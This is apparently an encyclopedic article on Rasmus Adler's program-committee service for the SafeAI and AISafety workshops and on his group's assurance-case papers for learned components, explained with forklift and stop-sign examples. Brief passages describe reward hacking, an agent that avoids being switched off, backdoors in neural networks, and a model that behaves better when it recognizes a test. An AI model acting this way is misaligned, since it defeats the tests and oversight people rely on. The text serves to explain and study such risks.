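# Rasmus Adler on the program committees of the SafeAI and AISafety workshops

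## Safety engineering, AI safety research and the two workshops

SafeAI and AISafety are two linked series of academic workshops about preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Both began in 2019, SafeAI at the yearly conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and AISafety at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Their founders wanted to bring together safety engineers and AI safety researchers. Safety engineers find the ways a technical system could cause harm, reduce the risk, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. AI safety researchers work on preventing harm from AI systems in particular, which includes alignment, the problem of making a system's goals match what people want. Rasmus Adler is a safety engineer. He is listed on the program committee, which reviews submitted papers, for at least three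 editions between 2022 and 2024.

Adler has worked at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Germany since 2006, according to his biography on Fraunhofer IESE's *Seminar* page for a course on safe AI. For his doctorate he developed "fail-operational" designs for systems such as ESP, the electronics that keep a car from skidding. A fail-operational system keeps working, perhaps in a reduced form, after one of its parts breaks. The research network ICT-AGRI-FOOD gives his doctoral topic as "Safety of Adaptive Systems", and the thesis seems to be *A model-based approach for exploring the space of adaptation behaviors* (2013), which is in Fraunhofer's archive. Its premise is that engineers can assure at design time that a system will behave safely only if they can predict how it will adapt. Adler then supported safety engineering in industrial and research projects,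 using models to represent hazard analyses and safety concepts, and got to know the standards of the car, railway, automation and medical industries. Later he turned to autonomous systems and coordinated work on runtime safety measures, in which a system estimates, while operating, how risky its planned behavior is in the current situation and takes steps to lower the risk. He is now program manager for autonomous systems. He also sits on standards committees, because current safety standards do not support this way of managing risk.

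### The classic method, on a forklift

Suppose a company wants an automated forklift to carry pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. A safety engineer starts by looking for hazards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the standard definitions: a hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Here the hazard is the heavy moving forklift, and one hazardous event is that a worker steps out from behind a rack and the forklift fails to stop. The engineer estimates how often workers will step out and how badly the forklift would injure them.

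The best remedy is to eliminate the hazard, for example by fencing people out of the aisles. If the warehouse cannot run that way, the engineer has to make the collision less likely or less severe, and safety requirements come from this step. Suppose the truck drives at 2 meters per second, needs half a second to apply the brakes after detecting a person, and then slows at 2 meters per second squared. It travels 1 meter before braking starts and another meter while braking (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). Its laser scanner must therefore detect a person at least 2 meters ahead, plus some margin. At half the speed, the distance falls to 0.75 meters, plus margin. Another requirement limits how often the whole detect-and-brake function may fail. Many industries grade such functions by Safety Integrity Levels, which the engineer derives from the risk assessment.

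The engineer then gathers evidence by testing the brakes with full loads, checking the scanner's software against its specification, and drawing a fault tree, which works backward from the collision to the combinations of failures that could cause it, such as a dirty scanner lens together with a warning light that nobody noticed. All of this goes into an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the forklift is safe enough for this warehouse. Many industries call this document a safety case, and Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965. Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers should start it when development begins and maintain it until they scrap the machine.

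Some risk always remains. A worker could trip and fall half a meter in front of the truck, too close for any scanner to help. The engineer therefore needs a risk acceptance criterion, a rule for when people may tolerate the remaining risk. The usual British criterion is "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets whoever is responsible for the risk accept it once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

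### What breaks when the function is learned

If the company replaces the laser scanner with a camera and a neural network trained on example images to recognize people, the truck can pass a stack of pallets at full speed and slow down only for humans. The hazard and the 2-meter requirement stay the same.

The problem arises at the component level. An engineer could require the scanner to report any object above a certain size within a certain distance, but nobody can write out which arrangements of pixels amount to a person, who may be crouching, half hidden or carrying a large box. Fraunhofer IESE describes this as a change in development, with sample data replacing the specification. Without a complete specification, engineers have nothing complete to verify the component against. Reading the code does not help much either, because the network's behavior depends on millions of learned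 numbers that people cannot easily interpret.

*Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference* (Barash, Castillo-Effen et al., 2019) includes a warning from a neighboring workshop on dependable machine learning that deterministic correctness, black-box testing and code coverage "may become irrelevant" for such systems. Code coverage reveals little because a single image can exercise nearly every line of a network's code. Black-box testing still seems relevant, since running the network on new images remains the main source of evidence about it. But this testing gives an error rate for those images, which applies to a setting such as a warehouse only as far as the images resemble it. Adler's own workshop papers address this gap.

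Standards have been slow to cover AI. According to Fraunhofer IESE, IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, hardly takes it into account. Two newer documents, ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 and ISO/PAS 8800, address safety and AI together. Engineers did not have them in 2019, and the institute finds them too abstract for choosing measures for a particular product. The institute sells a course on this subject, so it has some interest in the gap.

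The forklift's network also does not meet the 2013 thesis's condition that engineers can predict behavior at design time. This partly explains why a specialist in adaptive systems came to work on runtime measures.

### What AI safety researchers were working on

The other group came from somewhere else entirely. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field's concern with existential risk, describes how Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, and how his writing moved the subject toward decision theory and mathematics. For years there was no real system to test the ideas on. *AGI Safety*, a talk from the research group FAR.AI, puts the shift at around 2016, after which many theoretical problems became more concrete and leading AI developers set up safety teams. (AGI is artificial general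 intelligence, a hypothetical system that could handle most tasks a human can.)

The forklift can illustrate most of what these researchers were working on in 2019. Suppose developers train the truck's whole behavior by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. If they reward it for each pallet delivered, it may learn to carry one pallet back and forth across the delivery line because that scores best. Researchers call this reward hacking. Reward learning is meant to avoid it by inferring the reward from what people do or approve of, so that nobody has to write it by hand.

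Or the truck may deliver every pallet but knock over a shelf on the way, because the reward didn't account for shelves. This is called a negative side effect. The first AISafety workshop had two well-known proposals for preventing it, both listed in dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019*. Victoria Krakovna and three co-authors proposed a penalty based on "relative reachability". Roughly, the agent loses reward when its action puts situations out of reach that would have stayed reachable had it done nothing. It would lose a lot of reward for smashing a shelf, because that can't be undone. "Conservative Agency", by Alexander Turner and two co-authors, instead penalizes changes in how well the agent can pursue a set of other goals.

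Robustness, meaning that a system keeps working when its inputs differ from the training data or when somebody tampers with them, was a larger and less exotic topic. The best paper at the first SafeAI workshop, by an IBM team, was about detecting hidden backdoors in neural networks. Risks from more general systems were among the more speculative topics. An agent that earns reward only while it runs has a reason to avoid being switched off, and Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison had a paper on this problem at the same workshop. dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* also lists Philip Koopman and Frank Fratrik's paper on the driving conditions that engineers of automated cars must consider.

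Researchers disagree about whether AI safety is a new field or safety engineering applied to a new kind of machine. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers and lean toward the second view. They sorted the papers by eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, which is close to ordinary reliability engineering, and the smallest with undesirable behavior such as resisting correction. However, they searched mainly peer-reviewed work up to November 2023 and left out the online forums where much alignment research appears, so their sample was likely to look more like engineering than the field does. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) takes the opposite view. It accepts that many technical parts of AI safety are examples of safety engineering, but argues that treating the whole field as a branch of safety engineering would exclude projects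 that also aim to prevent harm from AI.

The off-switch problem is probably the clearest case for the second view. Engineers use fault trees to find parts that can fail, but in this problem no part has failed, because the agent is doing what its training rewarded.

### The same words, different evidence

The two groups used several of the same words differently. To a safety engineer, a specification is the document that defines what a component must do. To an AI safety researcher, it is more often the objective that developers give the system, and "misspecification" means that the system pursues that objective faithfully but produces unwanted results. For engineers, "assurance" is justified confidence, built up over a system's whole life, while DeepMind used the word at the time for monitoring and controlling a system in operation. The workshops' organizers knew about these differences. In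 *AI Safety Landscape*, a set of slides from February 2020, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called for more consensus on terminology and asked for "ontology and terminology mappings" between the communities.

The two fields differ more deeply over evidence. An engineer's assurance case covers one system in one setting. A case for a forklift in one warehouse is worth little in another until somebody checks that the floors and the people are alike. Papers like Krakovna's or Turner's concern a whole class of possible agents and support their claims with mathematics and small simulated worlds. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other, because a simulation of side effects will not get a forklift approved, and a forklift's assurance case reveals little about agents that nobody has built yet.

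Feakins and colleagues criticize the safety cases that AI safety researchers began writing for the most capable AI models from 2024 on. Their main complaint is that these documents mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behavior, whereas aircraft engineers treat an engine as safe because of decisions made throughout its development, with testing as one step among many. They also object to the threshold some researchers set for harm. One influential framework defines a catastrophe as "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths", while a safety engineer would document a single crushed foot. All three authors work in assurance, and they are judging a young literature by the practices of an older field. They concede that some engineering methods, such as formal verification, will likely be hard to apply to general-purpose networks. Still,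 their main complaint seems right to the extent that training choices cause the behavior in question, because testing the finished model can miss problems that examining its training would have revealed.

### Honolulu and Macao

An earlier workshop had tried to combine the two fields from the engineering side. *Call for Papers* (Alexander, 2018) invited system safety specialists on a mailing list to the first International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE), which was due to meet in Västerås, Sweden, in September 2018 alongside SAFECOMP, a safety engineering conference. One of Alexander's co-organizers was Huáscar Espinoza of CEA LIST, a French research institute. The steering committee included Stuart Russell and Roman Yampolskiy, both known for work on the risks of advanced AI, and Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles.

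SafeAI took the idea to an AI conference. Espinoza founded it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, Xiaowei Huang of the University of Liverpool, José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València, and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the defense company Lockheed Martin. The workshop met in Honolulu on January 27, 2019. Its aim, according to its first call for papers, was to "bridge short-term with long-term issues". The organizers also wanted to connect companies with university researchers, policy questions with operational ones, and idealistic proposals with practical ones. Topics ranged from reward hacking and the safety of AGI to standards and certification. The call also reached engineers through Gleirscher's *CfP* message (2018), sent to the same mailing list that Alexander had used. According to Barash and colleagues, the organizers received 33 submissions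 and accepted 12 as full papers and 10 as short papers.

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which co-organized the event, had a further motive. CSER wrote in *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), an announcement from that week, that regular workshops like this one "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers a place to publish good AI safety work. That goal concerns AI safety researchers and their AI colleagues, and the workshops could achieve it without any safety engineers taking part.

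AISafety followed in Macao on August 11 and 12, 2019, with CSER as a sponsor. Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Huang and Hernández-Orallo were again organizers, joined by Han Yu of Nanyang Technological University, Cynthia Chen of the University of Hong Kong, Freddy Lecue of the technology company Thales, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. In the invited talk, which was on safety engineering, John McDermid of the University of York presented a framework for assuring autonomous systems, written with Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli. Habli also co-wrote the 2026 critique of AI safety researchers' safety cases.

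In AISafety's call, the organizers repeated the wish to connect the problems of present-day AI with research on more capable future systems. They also wrote that the "technical foundations and assumptions" of traditional safety engineering are inadequate for systems in which AI algorithms, especially machine learning, interact with the physical world at increasing levels of autonomy. This claim was stronger than the one in the WAISE call, which was only that engineers needed to revisit current mechanisms. The stronger claim was still in the 2023 call.

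The organizers did not say which assumptions they meant, and their claim is too broad. For the forklift, the assumption that fails is that engineers can specify a component completely and then verify it against the specification. They can still find hazards, estimate risk and decide how much of it to accept, although the estimates are less reliable.

The second day in Macao was devoted to the AI Safety Landscape, a side project whose organizers hoped to draw up a generally accepted map of the field. They continued the work in New York on February 6, 2020, the day before the second SafeAI workshop, and considered whether the map should include AGI. Espinoza and colleagues recorded the argument for including it, which was that some AGI problems, such as value alignment, have analogs in present-day systems. They also recorded the argument against, which was that other AGI problems will not arise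 in practice until much more powerful systems exist, and so may matter less to safety engineers and regulators in the near term.

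## Adler's committee service, edition by edition

Adler was not on the reviewer list for the second SafeAI workshop, held in New York, or on any list for the third, held online in February 2021. His name first appears on SafeAI's *Committees* page for 2022, among 49 program committee members. The organizers also thanked him as a reviewer in the prefaces to two later workshops' proceedings. He was one of 53 reviewers named in *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) and one of 41 in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024).

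| Edition | Held | People on the reviewer list | Adler's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAI 2019 | January 2019 | No list found | Unknown |
| AISafety 2019 | August 2019 | No list found | Unknown |
| SafeAI 2020 | February 2020 | 47 | Absent |
| AISafety 2020 | January 2021 | No list found | Unknown |
| SafeAI 2021 | February 2021 | 41, 47 or 55, depending on the document | Absent from all three |
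| AISafety 2021 | August 2021 | No list found | Unknown |
| SafeAI 2022 | February and March 2022 | 49 | Program committee |
| AISafety 2022 | July 2022 | No list found | Unknown |
| SafeAI 2023 | February 2023 | 53 | Program committee |
| AISafety 2023 | August 2023 | No list found | Unknown |
| AISafety 2024 | August 2024 | 41 | Program committee |

Adler therefore served on at least three committees. The most important gaps are the AISafety editions from 2021 to 2023, because he could easily have served on those committees as well. The organizers left the reviewers out of all three calls for papers and referred readers to the workshop's website. The contents page of CEUR Workshop Proceedings' *Artificial Intelligence Safety 2021* (2021) lists the editors but not the reviewers, and the pages for the next two volumes don't list the reviewers either.

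Organizing committee lists exist for ten of the eleven editions, and some include a separate steering committee of senior advisers. Adler is on none of these lists. For the remaining edition, AISafety 2020, the nearest equivalent is the list of eight editors in CEUR Workshop Proceedings' *Artificial Intelligence Safety 2020*, and he is not on it either.

Other reviewers did become organizers. Andreas Theodorou of Umeå University was on the 2020 reviewer list and helped organize SafeAI 2023. Nikolaos Matragkas of CEA LIST was listed as a reviewer for SafeAI in February 2023 and helped organize AISafety that August. Fabio Arnez, one of three "additional reviewers" in 2021, was an organizer by 2024.

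### What the role involved

Reviewing was single-blind, so reviewers knew who had written a paper but authors did not learn who had reviewed it. Authors could choose to hide their names too. According to the calls for papers, including SafeAI's for 2022, each paper would have two or three reviewers. Pedroza and colleagues report that each paper at SafeAI 2023 had at least two, and the 2024 preface has the same wording.

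The call for AISafety 2024 set the length of full papers at seven to nine pages, including references. Submissions were due by May 10 and decisions by June 4, so the organizers had 25 days to assign the papers, collect the reviews and decide. Authors whose work the main conference had rejected could include the earlier reviews, so a reviewer might see other people's criticisms before starting.

Program committee members could also act as discussants, who critically reviewed a session's papers in front of the audience and joined the debate that followed. The 2021 call suggested drawing discussants from the committee or from the presenters of other sessions. The 2023 and 2024 prefaces describe the role but don't name the discussants, so it is unclear whether Adler ever was one.

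SafeAI 2023 received 48 submissions and had 53 committee members. Assuming two reviews per paper, each member would have written about 1.8 reviews on average. AISafety 2024 received 11 submissions and had 41 members, which gives an average of about 0.5 under the same assumption. With three reviews per paper, the averages would be about 2.7 and 0.8. They would be lower if the organizers wrote some of the reviews.

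So an average member who served at both editions wrote two or three reviews in total, a light commitment of perhaps a few days. In 2024, there were only 22 reviews to share among 41 listed members, so at least 19 members had nothing to review. Any given member had, at best, a slightly better than even chance of receiving a paper. At SafeAI 2023, an even spread would have given every member at least one.

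Reviewers could also submit papers. The SafeAI 2022 program includes one that Adler co-wrote with Jan Reich, a Fraunhofer IESE colleague who was also on the program committee. At SafeAI 2023, six of the 53 listed reviewers, including Stuart Russell, had papers in the program. This is common at small workshops, where the people qualified to review papers are often submitting their own. Organizers normally keep reviewers away from their own submissions, although neither preface mentions such a rule.

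### Who sat beside him

Adler was one of 23 people who joined SafeAI's program committee between the 2021 and 2022 lists on its website, while 15 of the 41 people on the 2021 list left. One of the 23, Francesca Rossi of IBM, had been on the 2020 list. The other 22, including Adler and Reich, appear on no earlier known SafeAI list. Many of the newcomers came from industries with long experience of safety regulation, with employers such as Airbus, Audi, Thales and the car parts supplier Valeo. The people who left included Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment research center at Berkeley, and Ramana Kumar of DeepMind, as well as engineers such as Philip Koopman.

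In 2023, 20 of the SafeAI committee's 53 members worked at universities, 17 at companies and 15 at public bodies or applied research institutes such as Fraunhofer, according to the affiliations in the preface. The remaining member, Rossi, listed both a company and a university. Although SafeAI met at an American conference, 38 members were based in Europe, including 12 in Germany, more than in any other country. As a safety engineer from a German applied research institute, Adler was a fairly typical member.

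The car industry had the most visible presence. BMW, Audi, Renault, the suppliers DENSO and Valeo, and the self-driving car developer Argo AI each had an employee on the list. Members from aerospace included Emmanuelle Escorihuela of Airbus, Umut Durak of the German Aerospace Center and Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center. Some members specialized in showing that systems are safe enough to use, including Philippa Ryan Conmy, who had recently moved to the University of York from the British safety consultancy Adelard, and Agnes Delaborde of LNE, France's national testing laboratory.

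There were fewer AI safety researchers, but some were well known. Russell and Roman Yampolskiy had been on SafeAI's lists since at least 2020. John Burden of the University of Cambridge, who joined when Adler did, had co-written a paper on negative side effects for SafeAI 2021. Sandhya Saisubramanian of the University of Massachusetts Amherst had given an invited talk on the same problem there. Brent Harrison, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on agents that avoid being switched off, was also on the list.

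None of the three lists that include Adler has anybody from DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Earlier lists included people from DeepMind, Victoria Krakovna in 2020 and Kumar in 2021. From 2022 on, the AI safety researchers on the known lists were mostly academics, so the engineers did not serve with the people who train the most capable models.

Adler and Russell probably did not work together on the 2023 committee. Reviewers mostly work alone, and with two reviewers per paper, Adler would have shared papers with only about two of the 52 other members. The 53 members form 1,378 possible pairs, so if the organizers had assigned pairs to the 48 papers at random, the chance that Adler and Russell reviewed the same one would have been between 3 and 4 percent. Organizers usually match papers to reviewers' expertise, which probably made the chance even lower. A reviewer in Adler's position was more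 likely to come across the other field by reading a submission or attending the workshop.

The AISafety 2024 list has 30 names in common with SafeAI 2023. Russell, Yampolskiy, Saisubramanian and Brian Tse, an Oxford affiliate, are missing from the 2024 list, as are some of the engineers, including Escorihuela, Durak and Reich. Huáscar Espinoza, the SafeAI founder, was a listed reviewer in 2023 and was on the steering committee in 2024. Burden, Harrison and Rossi were still reviewers.

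Most of the 11 new members strengthened the committee's engineering expertise. They included Alec Banks of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Bernhard Kaiser of the simulation software company ANSYS, and Rob Alexander of York, who had circulated the call for the 2018 WAISE workshop. The committee had weaker ties to alignment research than SafeAI's committee had the year before.

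Russell and Yampolskiy did not necessarily quit, because they may not have been reviewing for AISafety before. SafeAI and AISafety kept separate committee lists, and AISafety's lists for the three preceding years are missing. An edition with 11 submissions also needed far fewer reviewers.

### How reliable the lists are

Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021), in *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)*, thanked 55 committee members and three additional reviewers for reviewing. The last eight of the 55 are the organizers. The first 47 are the same people, in the same order, as on the SafeAI website's list for 2020, so a name on the 2021 list is limited evidence that the person reviewed that year.

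SafeAI's web page for 2021, however, lists only 41 reviewers. It omits ten of the first 47 in the preface, including Krakovna, and lists four people who are not in the preface, including Kumar.

A third version of the list, in the call for papers that Gleirscher circulated before the November 2020 deadline, helps explain the mismatch. It has 48 entries, with Yampolskiy listed twice. It already includes the four people missing from the preface but still has six whom the website leaves out, so it looks like an intermediate version between the 2020 list and the 2021 website.

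The affiliations also suggest that the preface uses an older list. It still lists Stefan Kugele at the Technical University of Munich, as in 2020, while the call and the website list him at Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt. Most likely the organizers updated their list in stages and then pasted the old version into the preface by mistake.

There is no such conflict for Adler's own years. The 2023 preface and SafeAI's website for that edition list the same 53 names. Their agreement is little extra confirmation, because the organizers probably copied both lists from one file.

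The organizers seem to have carried the list over from year to year. All 49 reviewers from 2022 appear again in 2023, in the same order, along with four new names. Somebody did update the list, since three members have new employers, but it would be surprising if none of the 49 had dropped out within a year. Adler's 2023 listing may therefore mean only that nobody removed him.

Adler's place on the 2024 list is somewhat better evidence of a new decision to include him, because that list differs much more from SafeAI's. But the organizers could have carried his name over from AISafety 2023. They may also have used an older source, since Chris Allsopp's listed employer changes from Frazer-Nash Consultancy in 2022 to Origami Labs in 2023, and back to Frazer-Nash in 2024. Alternatively, Allsopp may have returned to his old job.

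The workshops did not publish their reviews, and because reviewing was single-blind, even authors were not told who reviewed their papers. It is therefore not publicly known whether Adler took part in the reviewing, which papers he read, what he recommended, or whether he judged AI safety research at all or only work close to his own.

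## The assurance case papers Adler co-wrote for the workshops

Two papers Adler co-wrote for the workshops are public, though his reviews are not. Both deal with what an assurance case needs when part of a machine has learned its task from data. He wrote them with Michael Kläs, Lisa Jöckel and Jan Reich, colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE. Janek Groß, also of the institute, co-wrote the 2021 paper.

### Two criteria for a robot forklift

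*Using Complementary Risk Acceptance Criteria to Structure Assurance Cases for Safety-Critical AI Components* appeared at AISafety in August 2021. The group had reviewed earlier proposals for AI assurance cases and saw two weaknesses. Some proposals list the known flaws of neural networks and argue that developers have dealt with each one. This proves little unless the list is complete, and nobody can show that it is. Others end in a measurement such as neuron coverage, roughly the share of a network's units that the tests activate, but nobody knows how much coverage makes a network safe enough. The group suspected that both weaknesses arose because the proposals either left the risk acceptance criterion unstated or mixed several together.

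Adler and his co-authors put two criteria at the top of the assurance case, each with its own claim. The first claim is that the risk from the AI component's failures is as low as reasonably practicable. The second is that the probability of a dangerous failure stays below a fixed limit, at a stated level of statistical confidence.

Neither claim is enough alone. AI changes so fast that any fixed list of safety measures soon goes out of date, whereas what is "reasonably practicable" changes with the technology. But the best practicable system can still be too dangerous. The group's example is a state-of-the-art sign recognizer that misses one stop sign in 200, far too many for a self-driving car. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) explains that a numerical target alone can be too lenient.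 Suppose a machine warns its operator about a minor risk that people used to accept without a warning. Even a warning that often fails is an improvement, so the target would be easy to meet, and only the "reasonably practicable" claim would require the manufacturer to do better.

The group considered three ways to get the number. Minimum endogenous mortality requires a machine to add very little to the death rate people already face, and the failure rates it allows are so low that AI may not achieve them. GAMAB, a French criterion, requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, but often there are none. A positive risk balance requires the machine to cause less harm than the people who do the job now, which can be an easier target.

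The use case is a driverless warehouse truck. Human forklift drivers watch for eye contact and hand signals and adjust their speed. To match them, the truck needs a component that recognizes when a worker has seen the truck and is giving way. The dangerous failure is detecting a signal the worker never gave, and the target is at most one such false detection in N cases. The paper leaves N open, on the grounds that deriving it is specific to the function and not to AI. That is reasonable, but a positive risk balance would require an estimate of how often human drivers misread a worker. Without that estimate, the example does not establish whether any truck is safe enough.

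The group went through the phases of a component's life (specification, construction, analysis, testing and operation) to show that the argument under each claim is complete. Construction and analysis support only the "reasonably practicable" claim. Developers should continue these phases while the effort is worthwhile. For example, they should keep searching for better training settings while the model still improves noticeably. Testing supports only the numerical claim, because its purpose is to measure the finished network on fresh data. Specification and operation support both claims. The specification defines the "target application scope", the conditions in which the component should work. During operation, monitors must detect when the truck has left those conditions.

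The group expected critics to say that too little is known about which measures work, and that the numerical claim lacks support from practical experience. They replied that manufacturers could collect data in operation and strengthen the argument over time, which helps later trucks more than the first ones. They also warned that certifiers would need much more expertise than a checklist requires, and could no longer say they are responsible only for compliance and not for safety.

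### The stop sign formula

The second contribution was a poster, which shared a 15-minute slot with four others on March 1, 2022, according to SafeAI's *Program* (2022). Adler and Reich were also listed as reviewers for that edition. dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2022* lists ten of the program's twelve posters in the proceedings, but not this one. The slides, *A Framework to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022), refer readers to the February preprint with the longer title, which has the mathematics.

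Safety standards set failure probabilities for whole safety functions but not for software, because software does not wear out. Given the same input in the same state, it either always fails or never fails. Kläs and colleagues reply that some faults will remain in any learned component, and that engineers can estimate how often real inputs will trigger them.

Their example is a car that must stop at stop signs. The unsafe event is that the component misses a sign without warning that it might be wrong. This should happen for less than 0.2% of signs, and the engineers want 99.99% confidence in the statistics. They have 100,000 test images with stop signs, taken on public streets in Germany, which is the intended scope of use. If the car never leaves that scope, testing alone is enough to show whether the component meets the target. It passes if it misses fewer than 149 signs without warning.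 The limit is lower than 200, which is 0.2% of the images, because the engineers must allow for a lucky sample.

In practice the car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Call the share of uses outside the scope *o*, and let *f* be the upper limit on the failure rate that testing supports. Nobody can test everything outside the scope, so the group assumes that the component always fails there. The probability *p* of an unsafe event then satisfies

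$$p \le f(1-o) + o$$

With *o* at 0.05%, the limit on *f* falls from 0.2% to about 0.15%.

Runtime measures win some of this back. Suppose a monitor flags doubtful results, so that the car can slow down, switch to a simpler but proven algorithm or hand over to the driver. In the example it catches 85 of about 200 failures. That is 42.5%, but at 99.99% confidence the engineers can claim only about 30%. Call this share *m*. A second check, based on GPS, detects that the car is abroad. If half the out-of-scope uses are abroad and the check catches 99% of those, it catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses. Call this share *g*. The formula becomes

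$$p \le f(1-o-m) + o(1-g)$$

and the limit on *f* rises to about 0.25%, which is looser than with no complications at all.

The test labels may also be wrong. In the worst case, every wrong label hides a failure, so the group adds the share of wrong labels to the failure rate from the test. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the component in the simplest case must miss fewer than 64 signs instead of 149.

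| What the engineers take into account | Limit on the tested failure rate | Limit if 0.1% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Also use outside the scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Also a monitor for doubtful results | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Also the GPS check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The published formula is slightly too optimistic, by about three in ten million here, because its in-scope term should be *f*(1 − *o*)(1 − *m*). *f* and *m* also each have a 0.01% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 99.98%.

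The treatment of labels makes more difference. *An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022), another poster by the same four authors, puts everything into a single formula. The formula assumes that the monitor catches none of the failures that wrong labels hide, which would make the last limit in the table about 0.11% instead of 0.15%. This assumption is safer because engineers measure the monitor on failures that the labels reveal, and it may do worse on the hidden ones, since images that are hard to label also tend to be hard for the network.

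### An illustration with 3,000 tests

These numbers are illustrative and come from neither contribution. Suppose the engineer tests the robot forklift's gesture component on 3,000 independent scenes in which the worker has not given way, and it never wrongly detects a signal. If its true failure probability were *p*, the chance of no failures in 3,000 scenes would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 0.1%.

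The calculation depends on the scenes being independent. If they are 30 encounters filmed in 100 nearly identical frames each, the engineer has closer to 30 tests, and the same calculation gives only "below 9.5%".

Next, suppose that 1% of scenes in the working warehouse differ from the test conditions, perhaps because the night shift has new reflective jackets. If the component may fail in all of them, the limit becomes 0.1% × 0.99 + 1%, or about 1.1%, and more testing with the old jackets cannot bring it below 1%.

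If the component had instead failed in five of the 3,000 scenes, testing alone would support a limit of about 0.35%. If a monitor finished before the test had rejected all five scenes and the truck had stopped, there would have been no unsafe outcomes, and the limit on them would again be about 0.1%. The preprint's method is more cautious because it estimates the component's failure rate and the monitor's detection rate separately. A monitor that catches five failures out of five has a detection rate of at least 55% at 95% confidence, so the limit on unsafe outcomes is about 0.16%. Estimating the rates separately lets engineers measure the monitor on a different, larger set of failures.

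The formula doesn't count false alarms, so a monitor that rejected everything would get a perfect score. If the monitor also rejects 600 harmless scenes, the truck stops unnecessarily about one time in five.

### How far the argument holds

The test data must be new to the network, resemble the conditions of use and have correct labels. The formula covers only labels, as Kläs and colleagues acknowledge, and they leave biased and incomplete data for later work. They don't accept that a reasonable effort to improve the data is enough, because practitioners told them that making the defects negligible would usually cost far more than anyone could reasonably spend. An engineer can treat a known gap, such as the jackets, as out of scope, but unknown gaps remain, and the 99.99% does not cover them. Three of Adler's co-authors continued to work on test data quality without him in *Operationalizing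 Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), with partners from the University of York and the machine maker TRUMPF.

The least reliable number is probably the share of out-of-scope use, which comes partly from expert judgment. The group asks for pessimistic estimates. In the stop sign example, a share of 0.05% already takes up a quarter of the target. If the true share were 0.2%, even a perfect network would miss the target without the GPS check. The share also grows as signs and streets change, so the argument is valid only for a limited time.

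More advanced detectors compare incoming images statistically with the test data. The group recommended using them but thought it questionable to count them in the formula, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the scope. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) describes such a detector, which other researchers developed. The detector gave batches of German traffic signs uncertainty scores between 0 and 0.11, and house numbers between 0.88 and 1, but house numbers are easy to tell from traffic signs. When the institute tried person detection with two sets of photographs that were more alike, the unfamiliar set scored only about 0.45. The group's 2022 objection still applies, since the next unfamiliar images may look more like the training data than the house numbers or those photographs did.

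The probability of rare, severe failures is harder to bound. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million independent tests without a failure at 95% confidence, and about 9 million at 99.99%. The formula also gives all missed signs the same weight, whether the crossing is empty or full of children. Engineers could set a stricter target for the worst cases, but they would need enough test images of those cases.

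The group answers that the component need not meet the whole system's target, because other safeguards, such as combining several sensors, make it less likely that a missed sign leads to an accident. This holds only to the extent that the safeguards fail independently, and fog can affect several sensors at once. Monitors are also harder to evaluate when the network is better, because engineers have fewer failures to test them on. If a monitor catches 9 of 20 failures, engineers can claim a detection rate of only about 11% at 99.99% confidence. The method therefore suits moderate targets like 0.2% much better than one in a million.

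Neither contribution is meant to cover general-purpose models. The formula requires a defined scope, a rule for what counts as a failure, and tests that resemble real use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the most capable models will often be widely deployed, with many people using them in open-ended ways. It is hard to see what a representative sample of such use would be. There is also often no agreed correct answer, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a template for reasoning about added risk without one. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test would undermine the argument more directly, because its failure rate in tests would not put an upper limit on its failure rate in use. The formula has no term for this possibility, which worries alignment researchers.

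The method could still work for a general-purpose model used for a narrow task. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) calls for considering the harm a general-purpose model could do as part of a wider system with specific tasks. If a warehouse used such a model only to recognize hand signals, the formula would apply about as well as it does to any other network.

### Later work

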